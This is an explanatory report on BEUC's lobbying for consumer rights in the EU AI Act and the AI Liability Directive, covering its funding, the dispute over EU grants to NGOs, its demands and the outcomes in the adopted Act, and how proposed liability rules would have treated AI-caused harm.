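# BEUC's lobbying for consumer rights in the EU AI Act and the AI Liability Directive

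## What BEUC is, who funds it and what its lobbying record shows

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is an association of national consumer groups that represents them before European Union institutions in Brussels. Its initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. It works on food, finance, energy, medicines and product safety as well as digital policy. Since 2021 it has also campaigned on the EU's AI Act and on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed companion law on compensation. Most recently it has campaigned against postponing the AI Act's duties. Throughout, its basic request has been that people whom an AI system harms or treats unfairly should have rights they can enforce, alone or as a group.

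Six consumer organisations from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded BEUC on 6 March 1962, according to BEUC's own entry in the EU's lobbying register, which the watchdog website LobbyFacts reproduces in *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*. BEUC now has over 40 member organisations in 32 countries, according to *Agustín Reyna* (2026), a July 2026 biography of its Director General published by EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. Its members include Altroconsumo in Italy and OCU in Spain.

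Members decide BEUC's priorities at two general assemblies a year, as BEUC's *How we work* explains, and elect the representatives who sit on its Executive. Full members contribute 0.45% of their income to BEUC and affiliate members 0.30%, according to its *Financial Information*. BEUC reimburses the meeting costs of members that owe under €2,000 a year, which for a full member means an income below roughly €440,000, so that consumer groups from the newer member states can take part when the network settles its positions.

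Monique Goyens ran BEUC for 17 years and retired as Director General in 2024. BEUC's *Annual report 2024* records the handover to Agustín Reyna, who had worked there since 2010 and had directed its legal and economic department. Reyna's background is in competition law enforcement, and BEUC does a good deal of that work alongside its lobbying. For example, it was a party to the Google Shopping antitrust case for 13 years, on the Commission's side.

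### How an EU law is made, and how the AI Act works

Nearly every EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council vote on the result. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly across the EU, while member states have to write a directive into national law.

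A lobby group can try to influence the law at each of these points. It can answer the Commission's consultation before a proposal exists, send draft amendments to members of the Parliament, and ask its national members to approach their ministries, whose officials prepare the Council's position. Trilogues are harder to influence because outsiders do not officially see the drafts. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* count all of this as lobbying, along with less obvious activities such as open letters, opinion polls and commissioned research.

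The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its method comes largely from product-safety law, with duties that rise with the risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it. High-risk AI systems, those in categories the Act lists, such as credit scoring, carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, data checks, technical documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and some other systems, the main duty is transparency, so that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI faces few new obligations. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, have separate rules that lawmakers added during the negotiations.

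Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The deployer (called the "user" in the 2021 proposal) uses the system in its own work and has fewer duties. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A customer whose loan application the bank refuses is neither, and BEUC's demands on the Act were mostly about people in that position.

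The Act states its technical requirements in fairly general terms. European standards bodies write harmonised standards that fill in the detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. National market surveillance authorities check whether it actually does. Consumer groups therefore still have work to do after the final vote. From 2022 to 2024 BEUC and its sister organisation ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, ran a project to get more civil society groups into the drafting of AI standards. BEUC says one aim was to keep the standards bodies away from questions that belonged to lawmakers, such as fundamental rights.

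### The lobbying record

BEUC joined the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its institutions, on 29 October 2008 under the number 9505781573-45. The copy of its entry at LobbyFacts covers the 2019 financial year. BEUC declared lobbying costs of €2.5 million to €2.749 million for that year and 33 people involved in lobbying, equal to 24.75 full-time posts. Five people held accreditation to the Parliament. LobbyFacts also lists 194 meetings with the Commission, without giving dates.

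These costs cover everything BEUC lobbies on, so they don't show how much it spent on AI, which the entry lists as one of several dozen subjects. They are also for 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

LobbyFacts warns that BEUC's declared lobbying costs and staff numbers are "extraordinarily high" and that BEUC may have over-declared them. The warnings look automatic, because the same page also cautions that an organisation with accredited lobbyists is unlikely to spend less than €10,000, even though BEUC declares millions. They are a reason to treat the figures with care, but they are not evidence of misreporting. Still, a group like BEUC could easily over-declare by counting staff who work only on EU-funded projects, whom the EU Transparency Register tells organisations not to count as lobbyists.

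A newer entry would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the current guidelines require different financial information from different types of registrant. Trade associations estimate what they spend on lobbying, while organisations that represent no commercial interests, which normally includes NGOs, declare their total budget and main funders instead. Readers could easily mistake BEUC's total spending, €6.84 million in 2024, for the equivalent of a business federation's lobbying costs, even though it includes a project that tests heat pumps.

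The obvious federation to compare with BEUC is BusinessEurope, which brings together national business and employers' associations. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* shows that it declared lobbying costs of €6 to 6.499 million and 31 full-time lobbyists for 2023, with 18 people accredited to the Parliament and 451 high-level Commission meetings. Its costs were 2.2 to 2.6 times what BEUC declared for 2019, and it had a quarter more full-time posts. The real gap in costs is probably somewhat smaller because of the four years of inflation between the two declarations. Both federations' figures cover all the subjects they lobby on, so they don't show how much either spent on AI.

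BEUC had 28 meetings with the Commission from the start of the new Commission in December 2024 to 7 April 2025, and BusinessEurope had 29, according to *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, a Euronews report by Trindade Pereira. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025), an analysis of the same data for the campaign group Transparency International EU, found 5,813 meetings in total. These were the first results of a wider disclosure rule. Until December 2024 only Commissioners, their private offices and Directors-General had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission then extended the rule to all its managers, about 1,100 more officials.

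On this measure, BEUC met the Commission's managers about as often as the main business federation did. Only two other NGOs, the European Environmental Bureau and the European Federation for Transport and Environment, made the top 20. Companies accounted for nearly 37% of the meetings and trade and business associations for almost 30%, together about four times the 16% held by NGOs. The method affects these figures a little, because Transparency International EU counted a meeting once for each organisation that attended. Kergueno also cautions that access is not the same as legislative impact. Digital policy, including the AI Act, came up in 492 of the meetings.

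BEUC reports that in 2024 it met a Commissioner once, Directors-General or their deputies eight times, and other Commission staff 169 times. Most of those 169 meetings probably left no public record under the old rule. The new rule may also leave out many of them, because it does not require disclosure of meetings with officials below management level.

### Who pays, and the dispute over EU grants

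BEUC's income in 2024 was €6,812,002. BEUC breaks it down as follows.

| Source | Amount in 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU operating grant | €2,400,000 | 35.2% |
| Foundations | €2,037,284 | 29.9% |
| Membership fees | €1,881,316 | 27.6% |
| EU-funded projects | €303,363 | 4.5% |
| Other | €190,039 | 2.8% |

The two EU lines add up to €2,703,363, or 39.7% of the total. BEUC's operating grant, which pays for its general running, comes from the consumer strand of the Single Market Programme. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work. Luminate, one of the foundations, paid for a project on collective redress. The project included training on how to use the AI Act as a basis for representative actions, which are court cases that a consumer organisation can bring on behalf of many people. That year, BEUC spent about €25,000 more than it received. In 2025 it made a surplus of €363,612,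 according to RSM InterAudit's *Statutory Auditor's report*.

The EU is the largest single funder of BEUC, which exists in large part to lobby the EU. Critics object that taxpayers end up financing campaigns they may disagree with, which is roughly the complaint in the title of *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers’ expense*, a November 2026 statement from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group. They also worry that the Commission could fund groups that then press the Parliament for what the Commission already wants.

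BEUC responds that it takes no corporate money. Its policy, set out in *How we are funded*, is to automatically refuse funds from any company and from any organisation with strong ties to one. Defenders of NGO grants add that someone has to balance the business lobby. Writing for the German watchdog LobbyControl, Katzemich (2026) reports in *Defunding* that the largest companies and business associations in the register spent €382 million on EU lobbying in 2025, while environmental and climate NGOs receive about €15.6 million in EU operating grants. These sums are not directly comparable, since the first is total lobbying spending and the second is one source of income for one kind of NGO, but the difference is so large that a better comparison would be unlikely to reverse it.

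The counterweight argument addresses the imbalance between lobbies more than the worry about BEUC's independence. BEUC's conduct is better evidence on independence, because it has been willing to oppose its funder, the Commission. Its campaign against delaying the AI Act targets the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on AI.

Such grants became the subject of a major political dispute in January 2025, after the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf reported on Commission funding for environmental groups that supported the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme (Caccioppoli, 2026, *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame*). The grants came from LIFE, the EU's environment programme, and the Commission's representative addressed LIFE operating grants in that month's plenary debate (European Parliament, 2025). By April the Commission had conceded that some LIFE contracts committed NGOs to inadmissible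 lobbying, according to Table.Media's *NGO funding* (2025). The NGOs replied that nobody had told them to lobby. A European Environmental Bureau briefing (EEB, 2025) quotes the responsible Commissioner as confirming that the Commission neither instructed nor required NGOs to lobby members of the Parliament.

Both statements can be true, because applicants write their own work programmes, as Katzemich explains, and the programme then becomes part of the grant agreement. An NGO could therefore commit itself by contract to lobbying that no official had asked for. One fault the EU's auditors found in 2025 was different. The Commission did not properly disclose certain EU-funded advocacy, according to eucrim's *ECA*, a summary of their report.

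The EPP and the groups to its right then set up a working group in the Parliament to examine the contracts, which the Socialists, Liberals, Greens and Left boycotted. The public affairs consultant Mulder (2026) reports in *EU Friday* that the working group reviewed 119 contracts and flagged 63 for "reputational risk", but found no wrongdoing and no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby the Parliament. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch EPP member and one of the report's two authors, had said in February that the question was whether the practice was politically undesirable, not whether it was illegal. The working group adopted the report on 24 November 2026 by seven votes to five. Giufrè (2026), in *Last week, the EPP did it again*, a hostile account from the campaign group The Good Lobby, says that the report proposes barring NGOs from using EU funds for lobbying and excluding proven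 offenders from EU funding for at least five years. The report will not go to a vote of the full Parliament, but its authors want it to shape the negotiations on the next EU budget.

Neither Mulder nor Giufrè names BEUC in connection with these findings, though it is unclear from their accounts whether one of the 119 contracts was BEUC's. The original allegations concerned LIFE, which does not fund BEUC's operating grant. One of BEUC's smaller EU projects, Ecodesigned4LIFE, appears from its name to receive LIFE project funding. But according to Mulder, the 23 recommendations include a full ban on operating grants for civil society organisations. If the next budget adopted this ban across all programmes, BEUC would lose its operating grant, which in 2024 equalled nearly half of its staff costs.

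## The AI Act: consumer rights, redress and general-purpose AI

BEUC objected mainly that the AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in April 2021, barely mentioned consumers. Its definition of a "user" excluded anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as someone talking to a voice assistant at home, and people assessed by someone else's system, such as loan applicants. Providers of high-risk AI systems had to give users information and instructions, but the proposal created few direct duties to the people affected by AI. Those few were mainly disclosure duties, such as telling people that they were dealing with a machine.

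In *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), published the same day as the proposal, BEUC complained that people would have no right to contest an algorithmic decision and no remedy if something went wrong. It set out its full demands that October in a position paper, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), which also raised a concern about national law. The proposal would have stopped member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act itself allowed it, yet nearly all its requirements applied only to high-risk systems. Most other AI, including social media feeds and voice assistants, would have faced few European rules, and member states could not have added their own.

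### The survey behind the campaign

BEUC backed its case with a survey its members ran in nine countries in November and December 2019. According to BEUC's report *Artificial Intelligence*, a market research company put 22 questions online to panels of just over 1,000 people each in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 each in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. The survey also used a postal questionnaire in the first four countries. In those four, 64% agreed or strongly agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions, compared with 52% in the other five.

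The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of differences in national attitudes. Respondents in the group of five could answer "no opinion", but those filling in the postal questionnaire could not, and this probably lowered the share agreeing in the group of five. BEUC therefore reported the groups separately. It was less careful in a highlighted box in the 2021 position paper, where it gave 64% and 52% as the shares who thought that companies use AI to manipulate decisions "and abuse personal data". The survey report gives separate, lower figures for data abuse, 60% and 45%.

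BEUC also had an interest in the result. Its members ran the survey, one of them (Test Achats in Belgium) analysed the data, and the report was openly meant to influence the Commission's coming proposal. Chivot's commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, objected that BEUC had not published the full results. It also noted that the survey asked about bad service from automated systems but not from people, and that only 9% of respondents called themselves well informed about AI.

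These are fair criticisms, and people tend to agree when asked whether they agree with a worrying statement. But not all the answers were gloomy, and 91% thought AI would be useful for predicting traffic accidents. The survey is decent evidence that many people were uneasy but weaker evidence for any particular legal remedy, although 77% in the group of four and 66% in the group of five did want a right to say no to automated decisions.

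### What BEUC asked for in 2021

BEUC's broadest demand in the position paper was that all AI systems, including low-risk ones, should follow binding principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It argued that people harmed by an AI system do not care which risk category the system belongs to. BEUC also wanted to add more uses to the high-risk list, including insurance pricing.

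The Commission proposed to ban AI that manipulated people through subliminal techniques or exploited the vulnerabilities of children and disabled people, but only if this caused physical or psychological harm. An AI system that exploited a gambling addiction and emptied someone's bank account would have remained legal. BEUC asked lawmakers to cover economic harm and to drop the requirement that the manipulation be intentional, because a consumer could almost never prove intent. It also asked them to ban companies from social scoring and from using remote facial recognition in public places, and to ban emotion recognition outside narrow health and research uses.

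BEUC's most detailed demands concerned individual rights. It wanted consumers to be able to get an explanation of a decision, object to it and ask for a human to intervene if it had a significant impact. If a system broke the law, consumers should be able to complain to an authority or go to court, and receive compensation for financial and other harm. BEUC also wanted consumer organisations to be able to act for individuals, or in the general interest without a mandate from individuals.

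BEUC also wanted the Act added to the annex of the 2020 Representative Actions Directive, because the directive lets consumer organisations sue on consumers' behalf only over breaches of the EU laws listed there. It considered such cases the only realistic way for consumers to get justice, since few people would sue alone over a system whose workings they could not see.

Finally, BEUC objected to how companies would show that they complied with the Act. Most providers of high-risk systems could assess their own compliance, but BEUC wanted independent assessors to do it. In a chapter written with ANEC, it asked for harmonised standards to cover only technical matters. A standards committee could specify how to measure an error rate, for example, but should not decide which kinds of bias are illegal. Industry dominates these committees, and consumer groups rarely have the money or expertise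 to take part on equal terms.

### The business case for a narrower law

Business groups wanted narrower rules than BEUC did. In *EU AI Act* (2023), Lewiatan, a Polish business confederation, asked negotiators to narrow the definition of high-risk AI, to limit its scope in employment to uses that really were high-risk, and to protect trade secrets and source code. It also wanted to keep the Commission's technology-neutral, risk-based approach for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The reasoning behind such requests is that the law should regulate how software is used, because similar software can recommend a film or reject a loan application. On this view, rules for every system would impose costs on many harmless ones.

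BEUC supported a risk-based approach in principle and even asked for a clarification that spreadsheets with statistical formulas are not AI systems. Its proposed principles would also have been hard to apply in practice. BEUC did not want standards bodies to decide what "fairness" requires of a film recommender, so regulators and courts would have had to work it out, probably over many years. But a closed list of high-risk uses becomes outdated quickly. BEUC pointed out that the Commission could add new uses only within areas already on the list, and the final Act kept that restriction.

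### The 2023 negotiations

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, by which time ChatGPT had made generative AI a political issue. In July, BEUC published its recommendations for the trilogues in *AI and Generative AI* (2023). BEUC preferred the Parliament's text to the Council's on most points, including the high-risk list, users' rights and generative AI, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*.

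But BEUC opposed both the Council's and the Parliament's positions on classifying high-risk systems. Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or sorting job applicants, was automatically high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the Parliament wanted to exempt those that posed no significant risk. In September, BEUC and 117 other organisations called for a return to the Commission's version in a joint statement (BEUC-X-2023-109, also published by Amnesty International as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023)). They argued that companies would get to decide whether the law applied to them, that unscrupulous developers would exempt themselves, and that authorities would not have the staff to check. The signatories somewhat overstated how free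 companies would be, since they acknowledged in a note that the Parliament's version required developers to notify an authority, which would have three months to respond.

BEUC lost this argument, but the final exemption is narrower than the statement's signatories feared. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document this judgement before selling the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Credit scoring almost always involves profiling, because it uses personal data to predict people's financial behaviour. The exemption therefore matters less for consumer scoring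 than for tools such as those that sort incoming documents.

BEUC listed its other priorities in a letter to negotiators on 2 October, BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), with the reference BEUC-X-2023-125. It asked for at least five rights from the Parliament's text:

- to complain to a national authority
- to seek collective redress
- to know that a high-risk system is in use
- to get an explanation of a decision
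- to take an authority to court if it failed in its duties

BEUC's demands late in the process did not include an individual right to object or a general right to compensation, both prominent in 2021. BEUC seems to have concentrated on what the Parliament had already adopted, which made sense at that stage.

### General-purpose AI and the argument over tiers

In the same letter, BEUC asked for specific rules for all generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It warned that rules limited to high-risk uses would hardly cover ChatGPT or companion chatbots such as Replika. It also wanted the rules to cover companies of every size, noting that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

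Three weeks later, leaked negotiating documents suggested a tiered approach, in which the duties for a model or system would depend on its type. The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, sought a compromise between the Council's light approach and the Parliament's common rules for all such models, according to AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group. BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) called the scheme unclear and complex. BEUC expected that only the systems of very large companies would face adequate rules, while the rest would face weak transparency requirements.

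The Act did adopt tiers, though they are not based on company size. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models, based partly on how many people use them.

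This answers BEUC's objection only in part. A start-up's model falls under the heavier rules if it is powerful enough, but training such a model is so expensive that those rules will mostly apply to well-funded companies. The case for tiers is that the most capable models could do the most widespread damage and their makers can best afford the testing. This makes sense for large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, but tiers do less to protect someone manipulated by a small company's companion chatbot, because the harm from such a product depends more on its design than on the computing power behind it. The Act still bans harmful manipulation in general and requires that users be told the chatbot is a machine, but it gives them little other protection.

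Consumers also have no obvious way to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, now has an online complaint form, but people cannot use it to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Article 89 does give companies that build products on a model the right to complain about its provider.

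### What the Act ended up containing

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. BEUC called it "underwhelming" in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the ban on social scoring, the right to complain, collective redress and the inclusion of insurance on the high-risk list. It regretted that emotion recognition remained legal, that most AI toys and virtual assistants were "basically unregulated", and that the deal did not require independent audits of the models behind chatbots. The table compares BEUC's main demands with the adopted Act.

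| BEUC's demand | What the Act contains | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding principles for all AI systems | No general principles; few duties for most systems outside the high-risk list | Lost |
| More consumer uses on the high-risk list | Annex III adds life and health insurance pricing, but not car or home insurance | Partly won |
| Automatic high-risk status for listed uses | Article 6(3) exemption, unavailable for profiling | Lost |
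| Ban on manipulation that causes economic harm | Article 5 covers significant harm, including financial harm, and no longer requires intent | Partly won |
| Ban on all social scoring, including by companies | Article 5 covers companies, but only where the treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the original context | Partly won |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, with exceptions; Annex III makes other uses high-risk | Partly won |
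| Ban on companies' remote biometric identification in public places | High-risk under Annex III, not banned | Lost |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Article 26 requires it for decisions about people | Won |
| Right to an explanation | Article 86, for certain decisions based on high-risk systems | Partly won |
| Right to object and to human intervention | No such individual right | Lost |
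| Right to complain to an authority | Article 85, with no duty to decide the complaint | Partly won |
| Right to compensation | None in the Act | Lost |
| Representative actions | Article 110 | Won |
| Independent assessment of high-risk systems | Self-assessment for most uses in Annex III | Lost |
| Standards limited to technical matters | Standards can also cover data bias and human oversight | Lost |
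| Specific rules for all generative AI | Articles 51 to 55, in two tiers | Partly won |

BEUC's December statement gave the Act too much credit on insurance and slightly too little on emotion recognition. A year earlier, BEUC's *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection* had illustrated the need for insurance rules with a Dutch driver whose car premium rises because she lives in a poor neighbourhood. Annex III covers only life and health insurance, so her case would still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act does put emotion recognition on the high-risk list, which was BEUC's fallback position in October.

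The right to complain is also limited. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, requires the market surveillance authority to take a complaint into account in its work, but not to rule on it. BEUC's fifth October demand, a specific right to take an inactive authority to court, is not in the Act. However, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so BEUC's members can do so without a mandate from a consumer, as BEUC had wanted.

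Representative actions are BEUC's clearest win. Article 110 adds the Act to the annex of the 2020 directive on representative actions (European Commission, *Article 110*), so a consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a breach that harms many people. Getting compensation for those people is harder. The directive supplies a procedure but the Act contains no right to damages, so the claim has to rest on another law.

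BEUC suffered a less noticed defeat over national law, where it had wanted member states to be free to go further than the Act to protect individuals. Article 2 explicitly gives them that freedom for workers but not for consumers, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article does leave existing EU consumer protection law in place.

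### How much of this was BEUC's doing?

In its January 2026 position paper, *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC writes that it "successfully called for" the right to explanation in Article 86. BEUC did call for this right in 2021, when the proposal did not include one. The Parliament had added a right to explanation to its own text by June 2023, but it had many reasons to do so besides BEUC's lobbying. About 150 civil society organisations campaigned for protections for affected people during the trilogues, and the EU's data protection authorities had recommended broad bans on social scoring and emotion recognition in June 2021, before BEUC's 2021 position paper. The German consumer federation vzbv (2023) also asked for strong consumer rights and independent assessments, but its agreement is not separate evidence either way because it is a BEUC member.

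The Parliament's bargaining power could explain these results at least as well as BEUC's influence. Four of the five rights in the October letter, all of them in the Parliament's text, made it into the Act in some form. BEUC and its 117 co-signatories failed to remove the exemption from Article 6, where both the Parliament and the Council wanted one. Their claim that corporate lobbying produced the exemption calls for the same caution, because a match between what businesses wanted and what lawmakers wrote doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause.

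Article 110 is probably the best candidate for BEUC influence, because consumer organisations would use it most and had the strongest reason to press for it. But legislators may have included it simply for consistency. BEUC itself told negotiators that other recent digital laws were already in the directive's annex and that leaving out the AI Act would be inconsistent.

### A refused loan, and how to read Article 86

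Credit scoring shows how the changes affect one person. BEUC invented the case of Felix, a German whose bank refuses him a credit card because a credit bureau's AI used poor-quality data and scored him wrongly. Suppose instead that he applies for a loan and the bank runs the scoring system itself.

The 2021 proposal classed the system as high-risk, so its provider would have had to check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight. The proposal gave Felix no rights of his own, and he would have had to rely on other laws, mainly the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Under BEUC's demands, the bank would have had to explain the refusal and let him object and ask for a person to intervene. He could also have complained to the bank and to an authority, and claimed compensation. A consumer organisation could have sued on behalf of everyone with the same problem.

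The adopted Act falls in between. A 2026 amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, but once they apply, the bank must tell Felix that it uses such a system. He can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, and a consumer organisation can try to stop the practice in court. The Act does not entitle him to a new decision or to money.

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could try to satisfy this with a sentence saying that a scoring system assessed his finances and that his score was too low. How useful the explanation is depends on how regulators and courts interpret the article.

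BEUC argues in its January 2026 paper that this would not be enough. It relies on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about a woman who was denied a phone contract because an algorithm had rated her as too unreliable. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. The explanation had to be good enough for her to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. BEUC wants the same test for Article 86, so that Felix would learn enough to tell whether someone may have broken the Act, for example by using biased data or failing to supervise the system, and could then complain to the authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants official guidelines saying that companies should explain decisions without waiting for a request and, if they refuse, quickly give their reasons.

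The core of this argument is convincing, because a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. Some of the details go beyond the text of Article 86, which sets no deadline and gives people a right to obtain an explanation, suggesting that they have to ask for it. The article also binds the deployer, and a bank that bought its software may not know how the provider tested the training data. If a credit bureau produced the score, as in BEUC's original example, it may be unclear which company has to explain what.

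Article 86 also overlaps with the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and BEUC accepts that the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence where it applies. That right is clearest when a machine decides alone. If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at the score, the bank can argue that the GDPR right does not apply, and Felix would need Article 86. Whether he then gets a full explanation or a single sentence depends largely on whether courts and regulators accept BEUC's reading.

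## The AI Liability Directive: who must prove what when AI causes harm

The AI Act gives a refused loan applicant like Felix no right to compensation, so any payment has to come from liability law, the rules on when someone who causes harm must pay for it. The general rule across Europe is fault-based liability. According to EPRS (2023), the European Parliament's research service, the injured person has to prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant was at fault (for example through negligence) and that the fault caused the damage. This is her burden of proof, and she loses if she fails to prove any of these points. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove fault, and the defendant has to pay even if it took all reasonable care.

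AI makes fault and causation especially hard to prove. If a company trains a model on bad data and the model later produces a harmful output, an outsider can rarely see the connection. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives in response. One revised the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and extended it to software, including AI. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), was meant to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. Parliament and the Council adopted the first in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the second in 2025.

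The two proposals differed in who would have to pay and for what. Product liability falls mainly on the manufacturer and covers injury, property damage and loss of data. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to anyone at fault, including a company that merely used an AI system, and to any damage that national law recognises.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The proposal changed only how claimants could prove their case and left national definitions of fault and damage alone. Its first tool, disclosure of evidence, applied only to high-risk AI systems. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them would first ask the provider or deployer for the relevant evidence. If the company refused, the claimant could ask a court to order disclosure, but had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court would have to limit the order to what the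 claim required and protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who could see the documents.

If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence concerned. The defendant could rebut this presumption with evidence to the contrary. Refusing the claimant's own request before any court order would not trigger the presumption.

The second tool was a rebuttable presumption of causality. An AI case has two causal links: the defendant's fault has to influence the system's output, and the output has to cause the damage. The presumption covered only the first link. A court could apply it only if:

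- the claimant had proved that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, or the court had presumed a breach because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one
- the claimant had proved that this output or failure caused the damage

For example, a provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not count in an injury case, because filing documents does not directly prevent injuries. Letting a system operate outside its permitted area could count if the damage happened there.

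Further conditions for the presumption depended on the system and the defendant. In a claim against the provider of a high-risk system, the fault had to be a breach of certain requirements in the AI Act. The presumption did not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the court first had to find that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. The presumption mostly did not apply to people using AI privately, unless they had interfered with how the system operated.

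### BEUC's objection: the lawnmower and the insurer

BEUC's response to the Commission's consultation, *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022), had asked for much more. BEUC wanted the burden of proof reversed in every liability case involving automated decisions or machine learning, so that the business would have to prove it was not liable. It argued that disclosure alone would not be enough, because consumers often cannot interpret technical data and companies could use trade secrets as a pretext for withholding it. BEUC cited a 2018 Commission report on the old product liability rules, in which difficulty proving the defect and its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims.

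BEUC also opposed using risk categories in liability law. It accepted that they might suit the AI Act, which is meant to prevent harm. But liability rules mostly matter once harm has happened, and a "low-risk" system can still cause serious damage. BEUC wanted EU law to guarantee compensation for immaterial harm as well.

The Commission instead chose disclosure and presumptions, and explicitly rejected reversing the burden of proof because that might hamper innovation. In BEUC's press release the same day, *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), Deputy Director General Ursula Pachl said that consumers would find the new rules "practically impossible" to use. She said they would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit-scoring system discriminated against them. BEUC's position paper from the following May, *Proposal for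 an AI Liability Directive* (2023), gives a similar example of an insurer whose AI refuses someone a policy because of biased or incorrect data.

Suppose a lawnmower's guard comes loose and the blade destroys a pair of shoes. The owner has to prove that the mower was defective and that the defect ruined her shoes, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she ran over her shoes with a working mower, she gets no compensation. Pachl's comparison also depended on the new product rules. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, more than most shoes cost, and BEUC had complained about this threshold in January. The revised directive removes the threshold, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

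The refused insurance applicant cannot use product liability, even if the insurer's software is defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover lost money. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI product liability moving ahead with a modernised legal regime*, it also excludes infringements of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and claims against the user of a product. She would therefore need a fault-based claim.

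| What matters in court | Defective lawnmower, revised product rules | Insurer's AI, ordinary fault-based rules | Insurer's AI, proposed AI Liability Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | Owner proves it, sometimes with the help of a presumption | Not required | Not required |
| Fault | Not required | Applicant proves it | Applicant proves it, unless the defendant disobeys a disclosure order |
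| Link from fault to AI output | Not required | Applicant proves it | Court presumes it if the conditions are met; defendant can rebut |
| Link to the damage | Owner proves that the defect caused it | Applicant proves that the output caused it | Applicant proves that the output caused it |
| Which losses count | Injury, property damage and data loss | National law decides | National law decides |

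The AI Liability Directive would have helped her only in some cases. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a health insurer to disclose evidence, but not a car insurer, because car insurance is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. She might also have needed an expert to find the bias in the data. If the insurer had bought the system, the provider might have been at fault instead of the insurer.

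She could also have fallen outside the directive. It did not cover decisions that a person made after considering an AI system's advice, because the Commission thought such cases were no harder to prove than those without AI. An insurer could have relied on this exclusion if an employee signed off on each refusal. The proposal also left national law to decide which losses could be compensated, so it would not have helped her in a country that restricts compensation for purely financial loss.

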